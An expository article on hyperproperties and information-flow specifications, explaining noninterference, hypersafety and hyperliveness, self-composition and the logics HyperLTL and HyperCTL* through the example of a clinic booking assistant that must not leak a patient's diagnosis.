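# Hyperproperties and Information-Flow Specifications for AI Systems

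## Why keeping a secret is not a property of a single execution

A hyperproperty is a requirement on how a computer system's possible executions compare with one another. Most requirements that engineers write down are simpler and apply to each execution by itself. "The program never divides by zero" is one of these, and a single run that divides by zero refutes it. "The program does not reveal the password" can't be judged from one run alone, because what a run reveals depends on what the program would have output if the password had been different. Security researchers have studied requirements of this kind since around 1980, mostly under the heading of information flow. People now ask for things of the same form from AI systems, such as that a model treat two similar applicants alike, or that an assistant with access to private files not let the contents of those files affect what it tells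 outsiders.

### Traces and trace properties

A trace is the record of one execution, including its inputs, its outputs and, where they matter, the states in between. In a specification, a system is the set of all traces it can produce. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses infinite traces so that the definition covers servers that never halt, and it treats a program that stops as repeating its last state forever. The paper leaves open what a state contains, which matters because a requirement on traces cannot constrain anything the traces omit, such as how long a reply took.

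A trace property is a requirement that each trace meets or breaks on its own. Formally, it is a set $P$ of acceptable traces, and a system $T$ satisfies it when $T \subseteq P$, meaning that every trace of the system is acceptable. Clarkson and Schneider's examples include the rule that a program may not write to the network after it has read from a file, and the rule that every request eventually gets a response. An inspector with the full set of traces could in principle check either rule by examining each trace separately, without remembering the others.

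### A booking assistant with one secret

Suppose a clinic runs a booking assistant with access to a patient's file, which contains a diagnosis. A colleague booking on the patient's behalf sends a request ("Is there anything on Tuesday?") and gets a reply. For this colleague, the request and the reply are public, meaning that the colleague may see them, and the diagnosis is secret, meaning that it must not reach the colleague. The security literature calls these labels "low" and "high". They depend on the observer; the patient's doctor, for example, may see all three. A sensible worst-case assumption is that the colleague knows how the assistant works and can reason backwards from a reply to the diagnoses that could have produced it.

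In one trace, the colleague asks about Tuesday, the file lists diabetes as the diagnosis, and the assistant replies "Tuesday at 10:00, 40 minutes". We can't tell from this trace alone whether the assistant leaked the diagnosis.

The trace alone does not show whether the colleague learned the diagnosis. If the clinic gives everybody 40 minutes, the colleague has learned nothing. If diabetes patients get 40 minutes and everyone else gets 20, the colleague has learned the diagnosis, but a search for medical terms would miss the leak because the reply contains none. The same search would flag a reply that ends with "the diabetes drop-in is on Fridays". That line seems to reveal the diagnosis in the patient's file, but if the assistant adds it to every reply for every patient, it carries no information about this one.

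### Noninterference

What does settle it is a comparison: hold the request fixed, swap the diagnosis, and see whether the reply changes. Noninterference is the requirement that secret inputs make no difference to public outputs. For the booking assistant it becomes a formula over two runs, where $T$ is the set of the assistant's traces:

$$\forall t, t' \in T:\quad \mathrm{request}(t) = \mathrm{request}(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{reply}(t) = \mathrm{reply}(t')$$

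The diagnosis does not appear in the formula, so the replies must match even if the two traces have different diagnoses. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (2022) states the same condition for systems in general and describes it as the system behaving deterministically for a low-security user, which is why it is usually called observational determinism. If the assistant is deterministic, so that its reply is a function $f(r, d)$ of request and diagnosis, the formula is exactly noninterference: $f(r, d) = f(r, d')$ for every request and every pair of diagnoses. An assistant that makes random choices violates the formula if it gives two different replies to the same request, whether or not the diagnosis caused the difference, so such systems need other definitions.

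The idea comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. Earlier work had mostly written security down as rules about who may open which file. Goguen and Meseguer wanted to separate the policy, which states what must not happen, from the system, which may or may not comply, and they stated the policy in terms of what users see. Their system is a state machine that several users drive by issuing commands. Let $w$ be a sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who issued it, and let $[\![w]\!]_u$ be the output that user $u$ sees after the machine has run $w$. Let $p_G(w)$ be the same sequence with every command from members of the group $G$ deleted. Then $G$ does not interfere with another group $G'$ when

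$$[\![w]\!]_u = [\![p_G(w)]\!]_u \quad \text{for every } w \text{ and every } u \in G'.$$

The first group of users does not interfere with the second if removing everything the first group did and running the machine again leaves what the second group sees unchanged. In one of their examples, a file does not exist at the start. If the commands that create, write, modify or delete this file do not interfere with user $u$, then the machine must keep reporting to $u$ that the file does not exist, whatever those commands have done. A security policy is a set of such assertions. Multilevel security, the military scheme of clearances, becomes the assertion that users with a higher clearance do not interfere with users with a lower one.

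The 1982 definition compares a run with one in which the holders of the secret did nothing, whereas the formula for the booking assistant compares any two diagnoses. The two conditions are nearly equivalent. Deleting the secret input amounts to leaving the diagnosis blank, and if every diagnosis produces the same reply as a blank, then any two diagnoses produce the same reply. The converse holds if a blank counts as one of the permitted values.

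Goguen and Meseguer state that their approach does not cover user authentication or what an observer can infer, logically or statistically, from information the observer is allowed to have. If the colleague's own request names the oncology ward, the colleague can guess a good deal from that without any violation of noninterference. They also assume that the output function contains everything the system gives a user, and the two-run formula relies on the same assumption. If the assistant takes longer to answer when the file is thick, the delay violates the formula only if the trace includes reply time.

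### Four traces are enough for a proof

Could a sufficiently clever trace property do the same job? It could not, and a very small version of the clinic is enough to prove it. Fix the request, so that it drops out of the comparison. Shrink the diagnosis to one bit (1 if the patient has diabetes) and the reply to one bit (1 for a 40-minute slot, 0 for a 20-minute slot). A trace is now a pair (diagnosis, reply), and only four traces exist. There are also only four deterministic assistants:

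| Assistant | Its traces | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets 20 minutes | (0,0), (1,0) | holds |
| Everyone gets 40 minutes | (0,1), (1,1) | holds |
| The slot copies the diagnosis | (0,0), (1,1) | fails |
| The slot is the opposite of the diagnosis | (0,1), (1,0) | fails |

Suppose some trace property $P$ were equivalent to noninterference, so that an assistant satisfies $P$ exactly when it is secure. The assistant that gives everyone 20 minutes is secure, so $P$ must contain (0,0) and (1,0). The assistant that gives everyone 40 minutes is also secure, so $P$ must contain (0,1) and (1,1). But then $P$ contains both traces of the copying assistant, (0,0) and (1,1), so that assistant satisfies $P$ even though it is insecure, because its reply reveals the diagnosis. So no such $P$ exists. The same argument works with more diagnoses and more possible replies, using any two of each.

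Any trace property $P$ that rules out the copying assistant also rules out at least one assistant that leaks nothing. To rule out the copying assistant, $P$ must forbid (0,0) or (1,1). Forbidding (0,0) also rules out the assistant that gives everyone 20 minutes, and forbidding (1,1) also rules out the one that gives everyone 40 minutes.

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, had already proved a similar result for a more permissive requirement, that every legal public behaviour be possible together with every legal secret behaviour. A system that can produce every trace meets this requirement, because no public output rules out any secret behaviour. If we remove all its traces except those in which the public output copies the secret input from the previous step, the system no longer meets it. Removing traces can never make a system violate a trace property,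 so the requirement is not one. McLean credited Jim Gray with first pointing out to him that such requirements are not trace properties. Clarkson and Schneider give a shorter example, in which a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs do not depend on the secret. A system that always outputs the secret bit leaks it completely, even though the original system could have produced each of its behaviours.

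McLean's argument does not work against the two-run formula, so the four-trace proof uses a different one. The systems that satisfy a trace property $P$ are precisely the subsets of $P$. Removing traces from one of these systems, or merging two of them, therefore always gives another system that satisfies $P$. McLean's requirement is not a trace property because removing traces can violate it. Removing traces cannot violate the two-run formula, since if every pair of traces agrees, so does every pair in a smaller set. But merging can violate it, because the two constant assistants merged together give one request two different replies.

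McLean doubted that confidentiality has a trace property that could stand in for it as conveniently as one does for average response time. Average response time over all executions is not a trace property either, but he notes that Abadi and Lamport had a decent substitute, the average over a long stretch of a single trace. For confidentiality, one could call a trace secure if its public part does not help one work out its secret part, in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given string). McLean thought this would sacrifice the simplicity that made the permissive requirements attractive.

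*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that monitor a single execution and stop it when it is about to violate a policy. Firewalls and most operating-system access checks work this way. Because such a mechanism has access only to the current execution, it can enforce only trace properties, and not all of those. The absence of information flow is not a trace property, so no such mechanism can enforce it exactly. This limit applies to a filter that inspects each of the booking assistant's replies before it is sent.

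A monitor cannot enforce the absence of information flow exactly, but as Schneider notes in a footnote, it can enforce a stricter policy that implies that absence. For example, the clinic could block every reply once the assistant has opened the patient's file. That would be safe, but the assistant could then use nothing in the file, not even the patient's phone number.

### Sets of sets of traces

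McLean characterized noninterference as a set of trace sets rather than a set of traces. Clarkson and Schneider (2008), in the first version of *Hyperproperties*, named such sets and gave a general theory of them, followed by the full journal version, Clarkson and Schneider (2010). A hyperproperty $\mathbf{H}$ is a set of sets of traces, and a system $T$ satisfies it when $T \in \mathbf{H}$. A system satisfies a trace property $P$ when $T \subseteq P$, so any subset of the acceptable traces is an acceptable system, whereas a hyperproperty specifies which whole sets of traces are acceptable.

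In the one-bit clinic, an assistant may respond to each of the two diagnoses with a short slot, a long slot, or either, so there are nine possible assistants. The two-run formula accepts only the two constant assistants, which give every patient the same slot. McLean's permissive requirement also accepts the assistant that may give either slot to anyone. The smallest trace property that accepts both constant assistants accepts all nine.

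Every trace property $P$ has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of $P$, which Clarkson and Schneider call its lift. Hyperproperties also cover requirements unrelated to secrecy. "The mean response time in each execution is at most one second" is a trace property, but "the mean response time over all executions is at most one second" is not, because a few slow executions are acceptable if the others are fast enough. Once a system is modelled as a set of traces, every requirement on it is a hyperproperty by definition, so an engineer learns little about how hard a requirement is to check from knowing only that it is a hyperproperty. The difficulty depends on finer distinctions, such as the one between hypersafety and hyperliveness, and on the logic used to express the requirement. HyperLTL is the best-known such logic.

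Several properties people want from AI systems have this form. Privacy compares a model trained on a person's record with one trained without it, and leakage measures how much the outputs improve an observer's guess at a secret. Fairness compares two applicants who differ in a protected attribute such as sex, robustness compares two inputs that differ slightly, and reproducibility compares two runs on the same input. Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) formalises noninterference together with counterfactual fairness and monotonicity (raising an input never lowers the output). *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) classes global robustness, which relates a network's outputs on different inputs, as a hyperproperty.

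## Hypersafety, hyperliveness and the reduction to ordinary safety

A tester can observe only finitely many runs of a system, each for a finite time. Clarkson and Schneider classified hyperproperties by whether such observations can ever prove that a system violates them. This classification bears on whether a requirement still holds after an implementer narrows the system's behaviour, and on whether tools built for single executions can check it.

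Hypersafety and hyperliveness extend the distinction between safety and liveness that already existed for trace properties. A trace violates a safety property at a definite moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. The rule against writing to the network after reading a file is a safety property, since the trace up to the forbidden write is enough to prove a violation. A liveness property requires something that can always still happen. "Every request eventually gets a response" is a liveness property, because a response may still come however long the request has waited.

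### Hypersafety and k-safety

For hyperproperties, the evidence is a finite set $M$ of finite traces, which Clarkson and Schneider call an observation. Picture a tester who watches the system for a while, resets it, watches again and eventually stops. Write $M \le T$ if every trace in $M$ is the beginning of some trace of the system $T$, which may also have traces that the tester has not seen. A hyperproperty $\mathbf{H}$ is hypersafety if every system that violates it has an observation that nothing can repair:

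$$T \notin \mathbf{H} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists M \le T:\ \forall T'\ (M \le T' \Rightarrow T' \notin \mathbf{H})$$

Any system that could have produced $M$ violates the hyperproperty, so extending the recorded runs or adding new ones cannot remove the violation.

If $M$ never needs more than $k$ traces, the hyperproperty is $k$-safety. The 1-safety hyperproperties are the ordinary safety properties. For larger $k$, a system might split a secret into $k$ shares, all needed to reconstruct it, and output one share per run. The requirement that its runs never together reveal all $k$ shares is $k$-safety, because showing a violation takes $k$ runs. If the requirement covers secrets with any number of shares, it is still hypersafety, but it is not $k$-safety for any fixed $k$.

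### Hyperliveness and mean response time

A hyperproperty is hyperliveness if no observation can ever refute it, because some system that satisfies the requirement could have produced the same observation:

$$\forall M\ \exists T:\ M \le T \ \text{ and } \ T \in \mathbf{H}$$

The requirement that the mean response time over all executions be at most one second is hyperliveness. Suppose a tester records one response that took 10 seconds. If the system has 18 further responses of half a second each, the total is 19 seconds over 19 responses, and the mean is exactly one second. Enough quick responses will offset any finite collection of slow ones, so no finite set of traces can refute the requirement. Statistically, a large sample can still make a low mean very unlikely, but it can't rule one out. This calculation gives every execution equal weight, as Clarkson and Schneider do. If some executions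 are likelier than others, the definition needs probabilities. By contrast, a cap of one second on every response is ordinary safety, and one slow response refutes it.

### Two definitions of secrecy

Observational determinism, the two-run formula for the booking assistant, is a 2-safety hyperproperty because a violation consists of two finite traces whose public inputs agree but whose public outputs already differ.

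Daryl McCullough proposed generalized noninterference in 1987 for systems that may behave in several ways on the same input. The version that Clarkson and Schneider use requires that, for any two traces $t_1$ and $t_2$, the system also has a trace $t_3$ with the secret inputs of $t_1$ and the public inputs and outputs of $t_2$. Every public behaviour is then possible with every sequence of secret inputs.

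In the one-bit clinic, where a trace is a pair (diagnosis, reply) and the request is fixed, the two definitions give these verdicts:

| Assistant | Its traces | Observational determinism | Generalized noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets 20 minutes | (0,0), (1,0) | holds | holds |
| The slot copies the diagnosis | (0,0), (1,1) | fails | fails |
| Only diabetes patients may get 40 minutes | (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | fails | fails |
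| The slot is random | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | fails | holds |

The assistant that sometimes gives diabetes patients 40 minutes fails generalized noninterference because it never produces (0,1), a patient without diabetes who gets 40 minutes. A colleague who sees a 40-minute slot therefore knows the patient has diabetes, while a 20-minute slot doesn't settle the diagnosis. The random assistant satisfies generalized noninterference but fails observational determinism. If it chooses the slot by a fair coin flip, this failure is a false alarm, because the slot reveals nothing about the diagnosis.

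Generalized noninterference has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on which traces are possible, not on how likely they are. An assistant that copies the diagnosis 99 times in 100 and gives the opposite slot otherwise can produce all four traces, so it passes, even though a colleague who guesses the diagnosis from the slot will be right 99 times in 100.

The requirement is also hyperliveness, because whatever a tester has observed, adding the missing combinations gives a system that satisfies it. For example, a tester who watches the copying assistant a thousand times sees only (0,0) and (1,1), and the random assistant could have produced the same record.

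Observational determinism does not imply generalized noninterference once requests vary. Take a system with two traces, a request for Tuesday when the file lists diabetes and a request for Friday when it doesn't. Observational determinism holds because no two traces share a request, but generalized noninterference fails because no trace combines diabetes with Friday. The implication does hold for systems that accept every request with every diagnosis, or if generalized noninterference is defined to compare only traces with the same public inputs, as *Hyper Separation Logic* (Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier, 2026) defines it.

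### Every hyperproperty is an intersection

Clarkson and Schneider proved that every hyperproperty $\mathbf{P}$ is the intersection of a hypersafety property and a hyperliveness property, which extends a 1985 theorem of Alpern and Schneider about trace properties. In the proof, a system is refuted if one of its observations could not have come from any system that satisfies $\mathbf{P}$.

Let $\mathbf{S}$ be the set of all systems that are not refuted. $\mathbf{S}$ is hypersafety because the observation that refutes one system refutes every other system that could produce it. Let $\mathbf{L}$ be the set of all systems that satisfy $\mathbf{P}$ and all refuted systems. $\mathbf{L}$ is hyperliveness because, for any observation, either some system that satisfies $\mathbf{P}$ could have produced it, and that system is in $\mathbf{L}$, or every system that could have produced it is refuted, and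 those systems are in $\mathbf{L}$. A system in both $\mathbf{S}$ and $\mathbf{L}$ is not refuted, so it must satisfy $\mathbf{P}$. Conversely, a system that satisfies $\mathbf{P}$ is never refuted, since it could itself have produced all its observations.

For observational determinism, $\mathbf{L}$ contains every system and $\mathbf{S}$ does all the work. For generalized noninterference it is the other way round. The theorem is more informative for requirements that mix the two, and Cecchetti (2025), in *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage*, works out such a case. Suppose the booking assistant hangs forever when the patient has diabetes and replies otherwise. If the colleague has no clock, no finite wait distinguishes a hung assistant from a slow one, so no finite observation proves the leak. Progress-sensitive noninterference forbids such leaks as well as ordinary ones, and Cecchetti shows that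 it is the intersection of two simpler requirements:

- Progress-insensitive noninterference lets an observer learn something from the fact that output stops, but nothing from the content of the outputs. It is hypersafety, since two conflicting outputs refute it.
- Leakage-free progress requires the public events so far to determine whether another one follows. It is hyperliveness, since one can extend every observed trace with public events that never stop.

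Clarkson and Schneider classify a version of observational determinism as 2-safety, and that version allows a trace to stop early. A version that forbade programs from leaking information by hanging would not be hypersafety.

The theorem guarantees that a split exists, but finding an informative one can be hard. Cecchetti also studies robust declassification, which requires that an attacker not influence which secrets a program deliberately releases. The property compares four runs, one for each combination of two attacks and two secrets. Even its progress-insensitive version is not hypersafety, and Cecchetti leaves its decomposition to future work.

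### What happens when an implementer removes behaviours

A specification usually leaves choices open, and an implementer settles them. One system refines another if every trace of the first is also a trace of the second, so refining a specification can only remove behaviours. Refinement preserves every trace property, so programmers rely on it to develop software in steps.

Refinement also preserves hypersafety. If the refined system violated the requirement, some observation of it would prove the violation. The original system contains every trace of the refined system, so the same observation would prove that the original also violated the requirement.

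Generalized noninterference, like McLean's permissive requirement, can fail after refinement. Removing (0,1) and (1,0) from the assistant with the random slot leaves the assistant whose slot copies the diagnosis. Each removal counts as a correct refinement.

Suppose the clinic's specification requires only that the assistant offer 20 or 40 minutes. An engineer can implement it by always offering 20, by tossing a coin, or by looking in the patient's file, and all three programs refine the specification. A proof that the specification satisfies generalized noninterference therefore doesn't show that the program the clinic runs satisfies it too. The proof relies on the specification allowing either slot, but the program may use the secret to choose between them.

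Researchers, including Kammüller (2024) in *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, call this the refinement paradox. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that the name may be an overstatement, because refinement is meant to preserve the properties a specification describes, not the properties of the specification itself. That seems logically right, but it doesn't help an engineer who expected the security proof to still hold after refinement.

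The problem also arises with ordinary software components. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) considers a program in which several threads share a stack. With an ideal stack, where each operation happens in one indivisible step, no scheduler (which picks the next thread to run) can force a public variable to equal the secret. A published concurrent stack refines the ideal one, but the program no longer satisfies noninterference when it uses that stack.

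An engineer can require observational determinism from the start, which survives refinement but rules out every visible random choice. Otherwise, the engineer must prove generalized noninterference again for the finished program or use a stricter notion of refinement. According to *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025), the stricter refinement techniques developed for sequential programs fail under concurrency because they abstract away intermediate steps through which information can leak.

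### Self-composition on a three-line program

Suppose the assistant computes the length of a booking as follows, where `visits` is public, `diagnosis` is secret and the final value of `minutes` is the reply:

```
minutes = 0
repeat visits times: minutes = minutes + 20
if diagnosis == 1: minutes = minutes + 20
```

Observational determinism relates two runs of this program, but most verification tools check assertions about one run. Self-composition combines the two runs into one by running the program and then a copy whose variables are renamed `visits'`, `diagnosis'` and `minutes'`. The combined program starts with the assumption that `visits` equals `visits'`, while the two diagnoses may differ, and ends with the assertion that `minutes` equals `minutes'`. If the assertion can never fail, the original program satisfies observational determinism.

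The assertion fails here if both copies have two visits and the diagnosis is 1 in the original but 0 in the copy. The original's three lines take `minutes` from 0 to 40 to 60, while the copy's take `minutes'` from 0 to 40 and leave it there. The assertion then compares 60 with 40. This single run of the combined program contains both of the runs that expose the leak.

Now suppose the clinic changes the last line so that everyone gets the extra 20 minutes. The assertion then holds for all inputs, but to prove it a tool needs an invariant, a statement that stays true as the program runs. If the copies run one after the other, the tool has to work out that the original's loop ends with `minutes` equal to 20 times `visits`, and then the same for the copy. If the copies alternate, one pass through the loop each, the tool only needs to know that `minutes` equals `minutes'` after every round, not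 what the program computes. The algorithm in *Property Directed Self Composition* (2019) therefore searches for the invariant and the order of the copies' steps at the same time. *Reductions for Automated Hypersafety Verification* (2019) calls plain self-composition complete in theory but not practical.

For any $k$, Clarkson and Schneider combine $k$ copies of a system into one whose traces are $k$-tuples of the original's traces, then forbid every tuple that contains an observation proving a violation. This prohibition is an ordinary safety property, and the combined system satisfies it exactly when the original satisfies the $k$-safety requirement. The combined system can be much larger than the original, since two copies of a system with 1,000 states can have a million joint states. Verifiers that duplicate a neural network to compare its behavior on two inputs use the same idea.

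### Why copies do not help with "there is a trace"

Generalized noninterference can't be checked with an assertion about three combined copies of the program, even though its definition involves three traces. Such an assertion must hold for every choice of the three traces, whereas generalized noninterference requires only that some suitable $t_3$ exist. Suppose $t_1$ is (1,0) and $t_2$ is (0,1) for the random assistant. The trace (1,1) would serve as $t_3$, but the third copy can also produce (0,0), and the assertion fails on that run even though the assistant satisfies generalized noninterference. Fewer copies don't work either, because a violation is the absence of a matching trace, and examining a few traces can't establish that another is absent.

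Some requirements that say "there is a trace" can be rewritten without that phrase. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (Beutner, Carral and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a requirement of the form "for any $n$ traces there are matching traces" is hypersafety, an equivalent one uses only "for all". If a system satisfies the requirement, so does any set of $n$ of its traces, because removing traces cannot violate hypersafety. The matching traces must then be among those $n$, so the equivalent requirement can list the possible matches instead of using "there is".

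If a requirement says that a matching trace exists, its proof must give a way to find that trace. Schneider's *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* reports that self-composition handles a larger class of hyperproperties, including those that express security conditions, when engineers describe systems and requirements in TLA. Gospodinov and colleagues give the first proof system that covers any mixture of "for all" and "there is" quantifiers for programs that manipulate memory through pointers.

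### Is the class too broad to be useful?

One can object that a concept covering every requirement on trace sets gives no way to check any of them. The intersection theorem does not answer this objection by itself. Clarkson and Schneider wanted to use it to split a requirement into hypersafety and hyperliveness parts and verify each separately. They could do this only when the hypersafety part was $k$-safety, and had no complete method for other hypersafety or for hyperliveness. They added that no complete method could exist if the hyperproperties of interest needed the full power of second-order logic.

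The useful results concern subclasses of hyperproperties. Self-composition works for $k$-safety, and refinement works for hyperproperties that still hold when traces are removed, which include all of hypersafety. These subclasses also distinguish requirements that traditional security categories group together. Availability is ordinary safety if it means a cap on each response time, but hyperliveness if it means a cap on the average response time. Confidentiality can mean observational determinism or generalized noninterference, so an engineer can't choose a method knowing only that a requirement concerns confidentiality. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) applies the same classification to bounds on leakage.

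The subclasses are hard to use in practice because, as Beutner and colleagues point out, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary HyperLTL formula is hypersafety. They work instead with classes that an algorithm can recognise from the formula itself. An engineer can similarly check the quantifiers. Self-composition applies if the formula has only "for all traces" quantifiers followed by a safety condition on the chosen traces, but it may not apply if the formula contains "there is a trace".

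## HyperLTL and HyperCTL*, the temporal logics that compare executions

HyperLTL is a formal language for stating hyperproperties precisely enough for software to check. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced it together with HyperCTL*, a more expressive logic. Both extend temporal logics that engineers already used for single executions with variables that stand for whole executions. Before 2014, researchers mostly built a separate verification technique for each security requirement.

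### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes one trace at a time. Its building blocks are atomic propositions, which are basic facts that are either true or false at each step, such as "the assistant is offering a 40-minute slot". Besides "and", "or", "not" and "if", LTL has operators that refer to later steps:

- $\mathbf{X}\,\varphi$ ("next") means that $\varphi$ holds at the next step.
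- $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") means that $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ ("always") means that $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ ("until") means that $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.

For example, $\mathbf{G}(\mathit{request} \to \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{reply})$ means that every request eventually gets a reply. A system satisfies an LTL formula if each of its traces does, so LTL can express only trace properties.

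### Syntax and semantics of HyperLTL

A HyperLTL formula begins with quantifiers over traces. An LTL formula follows, in which every proposition carries the name of a trace:

$$\psi ::= \forall\pi.\,\psi \;\mid\; \exists\pi.\,\psi \;\mid\; \varphi \qquad\qquad \varphi ::= a_\pi \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi\lor\varphi \;\mid\; \mathbf{X}\,\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\varphi$$

Here $\pi$ is a trace variable, and $a_\pi$ means that proposition $a$ is true on trace $\pi$. The other connectives are abbreviations, with $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ short for $\mathit{true}\,\mathbf{U}\,\varphi$ and $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ short for $\neg\mathbf{F}\neg\varphi$.

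To evaluate a formula on a set of traces $T$, let $\Pi$ record which trace each variable stands for, and let $\Pi[i,\infty]$ be the same record with the first $i$ steps cut from every trace. The main clauses are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Pi \models_T \forall\pi.\,\psi &\iff \Pi[\pi\mapsto t]\models_T\psi \ \text{ for every } t\in T\\
\Pi \models_T \exists\pi.\,\psi &\iff \Pi[\pi\mapsto t]\models_T\psi \ \text{ for some } t\in T\\
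\Pi \models_T a_\pi &\iff a \text{ is true at the first step of } \Pi(\pi)\\
\Pi \models_T \mathbf{X}\,\varphi &\iff \Pi[1,\infty]\models_T\varphi\\
\Pi \models_T \varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}\,\varphi_2 &\iff \text{for some } i\ge 0,\ \Pi[i,\infty]\models_T\varphi_2 \text{ and } \Pi[j,\infty]\models_T\varphi_1 \text{ for all } j<i
\end{aligned}$$

The quantifiers come before any temporal operator, so each chosen trace stays fixed for the whole execution. The temporal operators advance all the chosen traces together, one step at a time.

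### Three secrecy requirements as formulas

Let $l$ be a public input, $h$ a secret input and $o$ a public output. With one proposition for each, the formulas are short, and Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives them in essentially this form. Observational determinism is

$$\forall\pi.\,\forall\pi'.\ (l_\pi\leftrightarrow l_{\pi'})\to\mathbf{G}(o_\pi\leftrightarrow o_{\pi'}).$$

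In words, if any two traces have the same public input at the first step, they have the same public output at every step. This suits a system that reads all its public input at the start. In a conversation, the colleague's second message may differ between two traces, and different replies to it then don't indicate a leak. Finkbeiner gives a pattern that fits this case, $(l_\pi\not\leftrightarrow l_{\pi'})\,\mathbf{R}\,(o_\pi\leftrightarrow o_{\pi'})$, where $\mathbf{R}$ ("release") requires the outputs to agree up to and including the first step at which the inputs differ.

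Noninference is a variant of noninterference that goes back to the idea of deleting the secret input:

$$\forall\pi.\,\exists\pi'.\ \mathbf{G}\big(\neg h_{\pi'}\land(l_\pi\leftrightarrow l_{\pi'})\land(o_\pi\leftrightarrow o_{\pi'})\big)$$

In words, for every trace there is one with a blank in place of the secret (here, $h$ is always false) and the same public inputs and outputs throughout. Generalized noninterference is

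$$\forall\pi_1.\,\forall\pi_2.\,\exists\pi_3.\ \mathbf{G}(h_{\pi_3}\leftrightarrow h_{\pi_1})\ \land\ \mathbf{G}\big((o_{\pi_3}\leftrightarrow o_{\pi_2})\land(l_{\pi_3}\leftrightarrow l_{\pi_2})\big).$$

In words, some third trace always combines the secret inputs of $\pi_1$ with the public side of $\pi_2$.

To see the formulas at work, suppose the colleague asks the booking assistant for two appointments, and the assistant offers one at the first step and the other at the second. Let $h$ be true throughout if the patient has diabetes, and let $o$ be true at a step if the slot on offer lasts 40 minutes. The request is always the same, so $l$ never differs. The last state repeats forever, so $\mathbf{G}$ leaves only two steps to check. The assistant has three possible traces:

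| Trace | Diagnosis | First slot | Second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no diabetes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| B | no diabetes | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| C | diabetes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |

Observational determinism fails because A and B start from the same request but differ in the first slot. Noninference holds because A and B each match themselves, and A also matches C.

Generalized noninterference fails when C is $\pi_1$ and B is $\pi_2$. The formula then requires a third trace in which a patient with diabetes gets 40 minutes and then 20, but A and B have the wrong diagnosis, and C has the slots in the wrong order. The formula should fail here because a colleague who sees the long slot first can conclude that the patient does not have diabetes. Noninference allows this leak because it only prevents the colleague from being sure that the patient *has* diabetes. If we add the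 missing trace, generalized noninterference holds, but observational determinism still fails.

The third trace has to match at every step, which lets the formula detect leaks that appear only when steps are combined. Suppose patients without diabetes get two slots of equal length (both 20 or both 40 minutes), while patients with diabetes get one of each, in either order. Either slot alone could be 20 or 40 minutes with either diagnosis. The two slots together reveal the diagnosis, and this violates the formula because no single trace combines diabetes with two 20-minute slots. A check that allowed a different matching trace at each step would miss this leak.

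Engineers can adapt these formulas when a system has to reveal something. Clarkson and colleagues consider a program that reads a password and reports at the next step whether it is correct. With $\mathit{pw}$ true if the password is correct, the policy in the one-proposition notation is

$$\forall\pi.\,\forall\pi'.\ \big((l_\pi\leftrightarrow l_{\pi'})\land\mathbf{X}(\mathit{pw}_\pi\leftrightarrow\mathit{pw}_{\pi'})\big)\to\mathbf{G}(o_\pi\leftrightarrow o_{\pi'}),$$

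so the output may depend on whether the password was right, but on nothing else about it. They also cap leakage at $n$ bits, for deterministic programs with a uniformly distributed secret, by forbidding $2^n+1$ traces with the same public input and pairwise different outputs. A cap of 10 bits takes 1,025 trace quantifiers, so this is practical only for small caps.

### HyperCTL* and choices in the middle of an execution

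HyperCTL* also allows quantifiers inside temporal operators. Such a quantifier ranges over the paths that continue from the current state of the most recently chosen path. A path records the system's states as well as the propositions true in them.

Suppose the assistant first picks one of two clinic sites and then one of two doctors at that site, and sends a confirmation containing a single bit $c$. The confirmation may reveal the site but not the doctor. An example of Clarkson and colleagues has the same structure, and their formula becomes

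$$\forall\pi.\ \mathbf{X}\,\forall\pi'.\ \mathbf{X}(c_\pi\leftrightarrow c_{\pi'}).$$

In words, once the assistant has picked a site in the first step of any path, all continuations from that point must produce the same confirmation.

No HyperLTL formula is equivalent to this one, because a HyperLTL formula depends only on the set of traces. For example, one assistant might use $c$ to report the site, and another might use $c$ to report whether it picked the first or the second doctor on the site's list. If the traces record only $c$, both assistants have the same two traces, one ending with $c$ true and one with $c$ false. Any HyperLTL formula therefore holds for both assistants or for neither, whereas the HyperCTL* formula holds only for the first. An engineer who can add the site to the trace doesn't need HyperCTL* here, because HyperLTL can then require that any two traces with the same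 site have the same confirmation.

Secrets that arise during an execution raise the same difficulty. If a patient types a password halfway through a session, the requirement has to compare continuations from that moment that differ in the password. Clarkson and colleagues note that HyperLTL cannot express this kind of requirement, and they show that HyperCTL* can by translating SecLTL, an earlier logic, into it.

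### Knowledge and shared deadlines

Epistemic temporal logic is an older way to write secrecy requirements. It adds an operator for what an agent knows. An agent knows a fact at some step if the fact is true on every trace that has looked the same to the agent so far. The clinic could require that the colleague never know the diagnosis.

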